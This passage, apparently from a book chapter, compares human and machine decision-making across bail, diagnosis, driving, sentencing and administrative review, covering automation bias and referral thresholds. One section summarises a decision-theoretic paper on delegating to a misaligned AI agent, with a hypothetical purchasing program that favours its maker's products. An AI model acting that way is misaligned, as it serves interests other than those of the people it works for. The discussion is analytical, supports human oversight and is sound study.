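*Psychological AI* cites Dressel and Farid's result as evidence that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid amateurs. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result under the original conditions. But on three other datasets, the algorithms predicted better than people. Their lead was especially clear when participants did not immediately learn whether each guess was right, and they also did better when both they and the participants received more information about the defendant. A judge hears about a released defendant months later, if ever, so the experiment without feedback is closer to a courtroom, though neither experiment used judges. Dressel and Farid's result still undermines the claim that a secret formula with 130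 variables must be better than a simple one anybody can check.

The quarrel over whether COMPAS was fair has lasted longer. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the Broward County scores and reported that, among defendants who did not offend again, the tool had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23 per cent of white ones. The company that sold COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that a given rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly equal shares of the Black and white defendants with high scores went on to offend. Both were right about the numbers. An invented tool that sorts two groups of 100 defendants shows how that can happen:

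| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Defendants rated high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 42 of 60 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

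The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, because a high rating means a 70 per cent risk in either group, but unfair by ProPublica's, because a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high rating if they are in group A. This difference arises, without anyone programming it, because more people in group A reoffend, so the tool rates more of them high, and some of those ratings are bound to be wrong.

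No cleverer program would remove the conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived it from an equation that holds for any sorting into high and low risk:

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − M)

If two groups reoffend at different rates and a tool's high-risk ratings prove right equally often in both, the groups cannot have both the same share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk and the same share of reoffenders missed, unless the high-risk ratings are always right. A court could equalise the errors by using a different threshold for each group, but then it would treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group.

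The equation also applies to judges, so replacing the tool with a person would not escape it, and judges don't write down scores that someone could audit. A more serious complaint is that p is based on who was arrested again. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, so a tool that predicts arrests accurately can still be wrong about crime.

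### Diagnosis and driving

The most striking recent results are in medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has language models play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose questions and tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how the company tests it. The system starts with a brief account of the patient, as a doctor would, and must request any further information from a second language model, which holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. Each medical test adds to the bill, and the system must eventually commit to a diagnosis.

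In October 2026 the journal *Science* published results comparing Microsoft's diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2 per cent of the time and generalist physicians 36.1 per cent. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

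The physicians in that comparison could use reference works, and the machine was a little more than twice as accurate as they were. In the 2025 version of the study they could not, and the machine was four times as accurate. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that each generalist worked alone, while hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. Neither the physicians nor the machine had to examine a patient, who might be frightened and forget when the pain began. Much of the machine's lead came from the underlying model rather than the simulated panel, since OpenAI's GPT-5 by itself, with a short prompt, reached 78.9 per cent on the hard cases.

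Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model in conditions closer to ordinary practice. They gave it the records of patients whom the Boston hospital's emergency department had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often beat the doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The records were real and incomplete, but the model's answers did not affect anyone's treatment. Microsoft plans to run MAI-DxO alongside standard care at the same hospital, with patients' consent, and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

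By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for people. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance, and human drivers would have had more than a thousand.

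The figure of 2.34 is an estimate. Waymo starts from police reports in the areas where it operates, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for location and type of road. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company also applies a 32 per cent correction to the human figure, because drivers do not report every minor injury to the police, whereas Waymo has to report each incident to the federal road safety agency. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate. The comparison cannot adjust for some factors, such as the time of day, and it hardly ever snows where these cars drive.

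An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the result. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places and years. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* puts the difference at 68 per cent for all crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

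Critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with everything else on the road, including old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an average driver is safer in the robotaxi whatever the reason, but the reason matters a great deal to a government that could require better brakes in ordinary cars and leave people at the wheel. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo, came closer to testing that option in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* They compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against drivers of recent cars, which commonly have driver assistance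 such as automatic braking, and Waymo still had about 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Deaths remain too rare to compare separately. At the usual American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over Waymo's entire distance.

### Language models on the bench

Researchers have also begun to compare machines with people on legal decisions. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that other researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether precedent supported or opposed the lower court's ruling and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy and hardly at all by precedent. Their later experiment, *Silicon Formalism*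 (2026), used a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges had given it in 52 per cent of cases.

If a judge's task is to apply the law as it stands, the model did remarkably better than the judges in these experiments. But the experiments used short, tidy files with a correct answer built in, whereas most of a trial judge's work is deciding which witness to believe. Even on the tidy files, it isn't obvious that the judges were wrong. Some lawyers think a court should bend a rule when it produces a harsh result for a particular person, and on that view the model left out a factor that should have counted.

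### Better at what?

To say that one decision-maker is more accurate than another, we need an outcome that people agree on and can observe. Diagnosis has one, because a biopsy or the later course of the illness usually shows what the patient had. Road safety also has one. Bail has one to the extent that the law defines it, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about more than the outcome the program predicts. For example, judges might care more about violence than about missed hearings.

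Sentencing has no agreed goal. Two men, aged twenty and sixty, commit a burglary together and have similar records. The younger man is much more likely to offend again. A judge who wants to protect the public will give him the longer sentence, while one who thinks people should get what they deserve will give both the same. A perfect forecast of reoffending would help only the first judge, and past cases could not show which judge is right.

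The argument from consistency applies to more decisions than the argument from accuracy, because people can measure inconsistency without knowing the right answer. Even without a theory of punishment, it is clear that something is wrong when the same burglar would get two years from one judge and six from another. A formula could give every such burglar four years, which would be fairer in one respect, though four years might still be too long.

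School places raise the same difficulty. If 300 children apply for 100 places, a program can forecast who would get the best examination results, but a council may prefer to admit the children who live nearest, those who have a sibling at the school, or those who would gain most from being there. Someone has to choose among these aims before anyone can judge how accurate the program is. Even when the aim is agreed, the more accurate judge may not be the one who ought to decide. England's examination grades in 2020 went wrong partly because Ofqual and the pupils wanted different things. Ofqual designed its model partly to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, while the pupils wanted grades for their own work. They had sat no examinations, so the model had very little of that work to use.

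## How can accuracy, cost and the harm of errors divide the work?

Where people agree on what counts as a mistake, they can try to calculate whether a person or a machine should decide. They need to know how often each makes mistakes, how much harm a mistake does, and what the person's time costs. Engineers started with a cruder method, a list of what people and machines are each good at.

### The Fitts list and the leftovers

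In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts published a report on the future of air traffic control. It compared people with the machines of the day in eleven short statements, which engineers still call the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint them in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The psychologists judged people better at noticing faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at reacting quickly and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

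Engineers call the division of a system's tasks between people and machines *function allocation*. A designer who takes the list literally only has to split the work into functions and give each one to the person or machine that does it better. Amsterdam roughly follows this advice in dividing parking enforcement between software and inspectors.

The psychologists warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and the list of tasks that humans do better has since shrunk. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that recognised faces and learned general rules from examples, and programs now beat generalist physicians at diagnosis in tests. By 1962 Fitts thought his own attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He wrote that year that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a machine to perform it, so a task stays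 on the human list only as long as psychologists cannot explain it.

Evidence is another problem. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a complaint from 1985 that such methods need large amounts of data on how well people would perform in a system that does not exist yet. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, a title that plays on the list's nickname ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation changes people's work, so an inspector's record on the street, for instance, is a poor guide to how well he will judge photographs. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list correctly predicts what organisations automate, mostly routine work, and that its critics never tell a designer whether to automate a given function. They have a point about the critics, but correctly predicting what organisations automate does not show that those functions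 should be automated.

Many designers skip the comparison and follow the *left-over principle*, which is to automate whatever a machine can do at a profit and give people the rest. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods object in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) that designers who do this don't consider what people can do, and only hope that they will manage. People are left with jobs that are too rare or too cheap to be worth automating, or too irregular for the designers to specify.

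Suppose an office handles 100 files a day, and 50 take one minute each while the other 50 take nine. (These figures, like those in the other examples below, are invented.) Software that decides the easy files removes half of the files but only a tenth of the work. If a manager then halves the staff, each remaining official has 80 per cent more work than before, all of it on the files where mistakes are most likely.

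### Predictability and damage

The Fitts list takes no account of how bad a mistake would be. *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) includes this by placing decisions on a map with two axes: predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current system performs, and how serious each error would be. A rising line, the "automation frontier", separates decisions fit for machines from those that people should keep, so a problem with more serious errors has to be more predictable before a machine may take it over. High-frequency trading is only slightly more predictable than a coin toss, but each error costs little, and machines do it. Dhar left diabetes prediction with doctors because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb and the systems of the time made too many mistakes.

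Better data can move a decision closer to the machines' side of the map by making the problem more predictable. Dhar also expects that laws limiting liability would lower the cost of error for driverless cars. But a cap on damages reduces what the manufacturer pays for a crash without reducing the harm to the pedestrian, so it is unclear whose cost the second axis measures.

The first axis measures the machine against chance, although the usual alternative to a machine is a person. Dhar puts long-term investing at the random end and notes that people typically do no better than chance at it either. Low predictability is therefore no reason to prefer a human investor, though it may be a reason to invest in the whole market instead of having a person or a machine pick investments.

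The computer scientist Katharina Zweig and her colleagues grade systems from the point of view of the people they affect. Krafft, Zweig and König, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, use two measures. The first is potential harm, including small harms that add up over many people. The second is the system's scope to depart from what those people can legitimately expect of it. This scope is larger when they cannot switch to a competitor, when they cannot tell from the result whether the system treated them properly, and when no person re-examines the output. Together the measures give five classes:

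| Class | Example | What regulators should require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software picks clothes that customers can send back | Little or nothing, since customers can go elsewhere |
| 1 | A search engine places advertisements | Basic disclosure and tests from outside |
| 2 | A company's software selects job applicants | Evidence that the system pursues acceptable aims |
| 3 | Software looks for breast cancer in scans | A full audit and traceable decisions |
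| 4 | Possibly, autonomous weapons | No use at all |

Up to class 3, a higher class means closer inspection of the automated system but does not by itself require a person to make the decision. Only class 4 rules out using an automated system, and Krafft and colleagues leave the threshold for that class to public debate.

They also point out that an audit cannot determine which mistakes are worse. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A court that applied his ratio to detention before trial would have to be more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure that a defendant was dangerous before jailing him. If it thought both mistakes equally bad, it would only have to be more than 50 per cent sure, and it would jail many more people based on the same forecasts.

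*Automated decision-making* (Ivanov, 2022) uses more criteria to choose between a human in, on or out of the loop. Machines can act alone on quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined setting where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with very uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop, and people should keep decisions that require high transparency.

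Ivanov's last criterion is doubtful because, as Krafft and colleagues observe, testers can examine a program's aims, whereas a human official's real motives stay hidden. The other criteria are sensible but can conflict, so Ivanov's list needs a way to weigh them against each other. Robodebt's demands, for example, were standardised and frequent but very harmful when wrong.

### When to refer a case

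An organisation can use a formula to weigh accuracy, cost and harm if it measures the harm of errors and the cost of reviews in the same unit. Suppose a machine proposes an answer in each case and gives a confidence p, the estimated probability that the answer is right. The organisation can accept the answer or refer the case to a reviewer, who decides it afresh. A wrong decision causes harm L, a review costs c, and the reviewer gets a proportion h of cases wrong.

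1. If the machine decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L.
2. If the reviewer decides, the expected cost is c + h × L.
3. Referring the case is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × L > c + h × L.
4. Dividing by L and rearranging gives p < 1 − c/L − h.

The organisation should refer a case whenever the machine's confidence is below 1 − c/L − h. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used similar reasoning to choose between a person and a machine for detecting faults, with separate probabilities for misses and false alarms. Computer scientists now train programs to decide which cases to hand over, a technique they call *learning to defer*. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) offers, as a natural choice, a referral cost with the same two parts, a charge for the expert's errors and a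 fixed fee.

With a review that costs 5 euros and a reviewer who errs in 2 per cent of cases, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a wrong decision (euros) | Refer if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.975 |
| 10,000 | 0.9795 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.979995 |

Take a case in which the machine is 95 per cent confident, and a human reviewer would cost 5 euros and be wrong 2 per cent of the time. If a mistake costs 100 euros, the expected cost is 5 euros for the machine's decision and 7 for the reviewer's, so the machine should decide. If a mistake costs 10,000 euros, the expected costs are 500 and 205 euros, so the case should go to the reviewer.

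High stakes favour the more accurate decider, which may be the machine. As L grows, the cost of the review becomes negligible and the threshold rises towards 1 − h, here 0.98, without passing it. If the machine is 99 per cent confident and a mistake costs a million euros, its expected cost is 10,000 euros and the reviewer's is 20,005. High stakes also make it worth paying for a better reviewer. A reviewer who errs in only 0.5 per cent of cases would raise the limit to 0.995, and the 99 per cent case would then go to a person.

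If reviews cost nothing, the rule depends only on accuracy. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from this version, in which the machine hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts, the machine may decide if it is at least as likely to be right as the best expert.

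These results concern the expert's accuracy on the case at hand, which can differ from the expert's average accuracy. A reviewer who errs in 2 per cent of all files may err in 15 per cent of those the machine flags as uncertain, if both are missing the same document. In other cases the reviewer may have decisive information that the machine lacks, like the colleague who has heard about the professor's broken leg.

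An expert's accuracy can also change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of cancer-free cases early in the morning but only 71.70 per cent late in the morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a program that tracks an expert's recent results and refers fewer cases to the expert when accuracy drops. With simulated experts, it outperformed methods that assume a constant error rate. But the program gets an expert's results only on the cases it refers, so if it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it has no new results to show whether her accuracy has recovered.

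### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each case separately, but a machine's mistakes often occur together. Suppose officials handling 10,000 files make unrelated mistakes in 1 per cent of them, which gives about 100 wrong decisions. If software handles the files instead, and has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision wrong, the expected number of mistakes is again 100, but the software will make either none or 10,000. An appeals office that can deal with a few hundred complaints could handle the officials' mistakes but not 10,000. Each mistake then does more harm because there are so many others, and a fixed L cannot express this. However, one correction removes a shared flaw once somebody has found it.

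A single figure for L can also hide whether a mistake is reversible. A council can refund a parking fine, but a benefits agency cannot give back the home that a family lost over a false debt. L should be higher for irreversible decisions, and it may be better to delay them, an option the rule does not include. For example, if a missing document will arrive next week, both the machine and the reviewer should wait for it.

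Accuracy figures may be wrong because many people never appeal. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, gets 1,000 wrong, and loses 100 appeals. If it counts only lost appeals as errors, it will put its error rate at 1 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. A program trained on its files will learn the other 900 mistakes as correct answers. It may then report high confidence when it repeats them, so the rule will not send those cases to a reviewer.

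The rule works only if the machine's confidence is *well calibrated*, meaning, for example, that it is right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence. Suppose it reports 99 per cent but is right only 90 per cent of the time, and a mistake costs 10,000 euros. The rule leaves these cases to the machine at an expected cost of 1,000 euros each, although a review would have cost 205. A program can also be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident on rare cases. Dhar considers such "edge cases" perhaps the biggest challenge for machines that learn from data, since nobody can be sure what the machine has learned about them.

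The threshold also depends on whose loss L measures. Suppose a wrong decision costs the agency 100 euros to correct but costs the person concerned 10,000. An agency that considers only its own costs will correctly calculate a threshold of 0.93. If it counted the person's loss, the threshold would be about 0.98. The agency therefore leaves the cases between these two thresholds to the machine, although a review would be well worth its 5 euros. A duty to pay full compensation would bring the agency's threshold closer to the higher figure, but only to the extent that people claim the money.

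### Delegating to a machine with other aims

The referral rule assumes that everyone, including whoever built the machine, agrees on what counts as a wrong decision. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Their model has a *principal*, who may hand over a decision, and an *agent*, such as an AI system, which would make it. Each has beliefs about the world and a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is for them. Each picks the act with the highest expected utility. The principal does not know the agent's exact beliefs or utility function, but she can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

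In the paper's technical sense, the principal *values* the agent if, for every set of options she might face, she expects its choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. She judges this by her own beliefs and utilities. She could delegate any decision to an agent she values in this sense.

If the principal and the agent have the same utilities, an earlier theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues shows that the principal values the agent exactly when she *totally trusts* it. This means that whenever she learns that the agent's estimate of a quantity is at least t, her own estimate must be at least t too. For example, if a shopkeeper totally trusts a program and learns that it estimates a new product's earnings at 1,000 euros or more, she must also expect at least 1,000 euros.

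Herrmann and colleagues prove a theorem for agents whose utilities may differ from the principal's. She values such an agent exactly when the following holds for every combination of beliefs and utilities that it might have: if she learned that the agent had that combination, and then preferred one act to another, the agent would prefer it too. The core of the proof is a trap for any agent that fails this test:

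1. Suppose one possible type of agent prefers act B to act A, while the principal, if she knew that she was dealing with this type, would prefer A.
2. Construct two options that have the same result if the agent is of any other type. If it is of this type, the first option leads to A and the second to B.
3. An agent of this type chooses the second option.
4. The principal would have done better to choose the first option herself, so there is at least one decision that she should not delegate.

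The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and utilities, and that the principal may face artificial options like those in step 2. Further conditions cover cases such as ties.

Universal delegation therefore requires near-perfect alignment, meaning agreement between the agent's aims and the principal's. This standard is extremely strict, because an agent fails it if the principal expects to do even slightly worse by delegating on a single set of options, however much she would gain on all the others. The theorem is a good reason not to give a machine authority over every decision, but it provides little reason to keep one from issuing parking fines.

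Limited delegation can be rational even when the principal and the agent disagree considerably. In one of the paper's examples, the principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. She will be offered a ticket that pays, say, one euro if it rains, but she does not yet know its price. The agent shares her goals and will estimate the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She is sure that the agent is underconfident, and that rain is certain if its estimate is 60 per cent and impossible if its estimate is 40 per cent.

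If the ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys it only when it is going to rain, which earns her 25 cents on average. On her own, she would expect to earn nothing. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the agent never buys it, and she would not have bought it on her own either. Delegating is no worse for her at any price. She and the agent still disagree, because if she heard the 60 per cent forecast, she would want the 90-cent ticket that the agent turns down.

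The principal can accept some choices she expects to be bad, as long as she does better overall. Herrmann and colleagues count an error whenever someone accepts a losing gamble or rejects a winning one. They weight each error by its size and by how likely the situation is to arise, and delegation is rational if the agent's total is no higher than the principal's. Suppose a purchasing program favours its maker's products, which costs a company 2 euros per order, but also finds savings of 6 euros per order that the staff would miss. The company gains 4 euros per order by delegating, but it should still not let the program decide whether to replace the program with a competitor's.

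Agents may also differ in *reach*, the range of options open to them. A program that negotiates with thousands of suppliers at once will find bargains that no employee would, and perhaps also ways to lose a great deal of money. The company then has to compare how well its staff would handle the decisions they face with how well the program would handle a different set.

A company can learn by trial and error which purchases to delegate, because it can tolerate some bad orders. Herrmann and colleagues concede that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise, and recommend their calculation for decisions that are grave or happen only once. But a principal has the least evidence about how the agent will behave in those decisions. The model is also limited for public decisions because it measures success only by the principal's utilities. An immigration ministry that wanted to save money could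 rationally delegate its asylum decisions to a program that served that aim and gave no weight to what happens to a refugee it wrongly sends back.

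## Does a person who checks the machine keep control of the decision?

Under the referral rule, a reviewer decides each referred case afresh, but in most offices the reviewer sees the machine's answer first and only has to approve it. This arrangement is the usual compromise for serious decisions, and many laws now require some version of it, because it is meant to combine the machine's accuracy with a person's common sense. But the person controls the outcome only if she notices when a recommendation is wrong and then changes it. Researchers have measured how often people do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

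### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examines the role of operators in industrial plants and cockpits after a computer has taken over the routine work. Designers who think people are unreliable still leave operators the remaining tasks and expect them to monitor the computer and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. After months of watching a screen, the expert may perform like the beginner. He will also need more skill than usual, because he has to step in when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge adds that the operator won't know the state of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came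 in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who responds to an alarm has no time to do this.

Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Managers may make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.

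The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, using more information in less time, so he could not check each one as it happens even if he never got bored. At most he can judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls checking the computer an "impossible task" and concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

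Unlike a pilot, an official with a benefits file can put it aside and think, but she needs practice as much as a pilot does. Software that settles the easy files takes away the cases on which earlier officials learned the job. Bainbridge feared that the first generation of automated plants was relying on skills that later operators would never acquire.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists for this bias. Each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and with each mammogram saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up these ratings, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

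Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. All of them could see the mammogram. Part of the drop reflects the loss of a useful hint, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of any system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

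People can also miss something because the machine did not point it out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the software and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many such cases.

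Warning people about the problem does not remove it. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a twenty-hour course in using AI. Half of them could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the other half, who could consult the same model without those errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so we don't know from it how much worse they would have done. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert. An agency that replaces the software with a junior official who drafts decisions for a senior one may therefore keep much of the bias.

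### Do people and machines decide better together?

An approval step could still be worthwhile if people corrected more mistakes than they introduced. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision. The 370 results used different scales, so the researchers converted each into Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

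| Performance of the combination | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks of creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So people usually did better with the machine's help than alone, but on average the organisation would have done better by leaving the task to either the person or the machine, whichever was more accurate. The gain in creative tasks is estimated from only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between that gain and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant.

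One set of experiments in the analysis illustrates the last two rows. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with its help. So for every hundred reviews, they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, reviewers help least with the systems that outperform them, which are the ones an agency has most reason to buy.

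Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier analysis is striking, since the two share almost no studies.

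Medical studies have produced results on both sides. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74 for those who could not, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92.

AI support worked much better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with the usual practice of two radiologists reading each scan, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Sánchez suggests that such help works because the software marks a spot that the radiologist can quickly inspect, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone,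 so we cannot tell from it how much the radiologists added.

### Losing the skill

A reviewer who starts out better than the machine may not stay better. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In pooled trials, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by about 8 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined what happens when the software is off.

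Four Polish centres had introduced the software at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

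The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but something else may have changed that winter. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not fall.

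A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations in the first phase, 39.5 per cent in the second and 36.3 per cent in the third. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed between 27 and 28 per cent throughout.

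Both results could be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing the smallest ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and if they paid it little attention, they would not have come to depend on it much. Two studies of one procedure can't settle how fast professional skill decays, but they do show that it can be studied by switching the machine off now and then and measuring how well people perform without it.

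### Four hundred cases a day

Laboratory participants usually have time to look at each case. In a hypothetical benefits office, a clerk must approve or reject 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day, so she has 63 seconds for each. Opening the file and recording the result take 20 seconds, which leaves 43 to read the claim, compare it with the evidence and form a view.

If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 70 a day. Checking all 400 would take 40 hours, or nearly six clerks, and would probably cost more than the software saves. Say the software is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, which makes 12 a day. She has two ways to spend her time:

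- She checks 70 files properly, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. The 70 files will contain about two of the mistakes, so ten go out under her name even if she never errs.
- She skims all 400. Perhaps she catches three of the 12 mistakes but also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 388 correct recommendations, or about four. The office now sends out 13 wrong decisions instead of 12.

Her incentives make the problem worse, because approval takes one click and is right 97 per cent of the time. If overruling the software requires a ten-minute note, each objection takes the time she has for more than nine other cases. She will soon learn to object rarely, without anyone telling her to. An officer who approves a list of military targets may have even less time for each one.

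The office would do better to send her the 70 cases with the software's lowest confidence scores. If these include nine of the 12 mistakes, she could correct most of them. The software would decide the other 330 cases, as it already did in practice, and the office would have to defend those as automated decisions.

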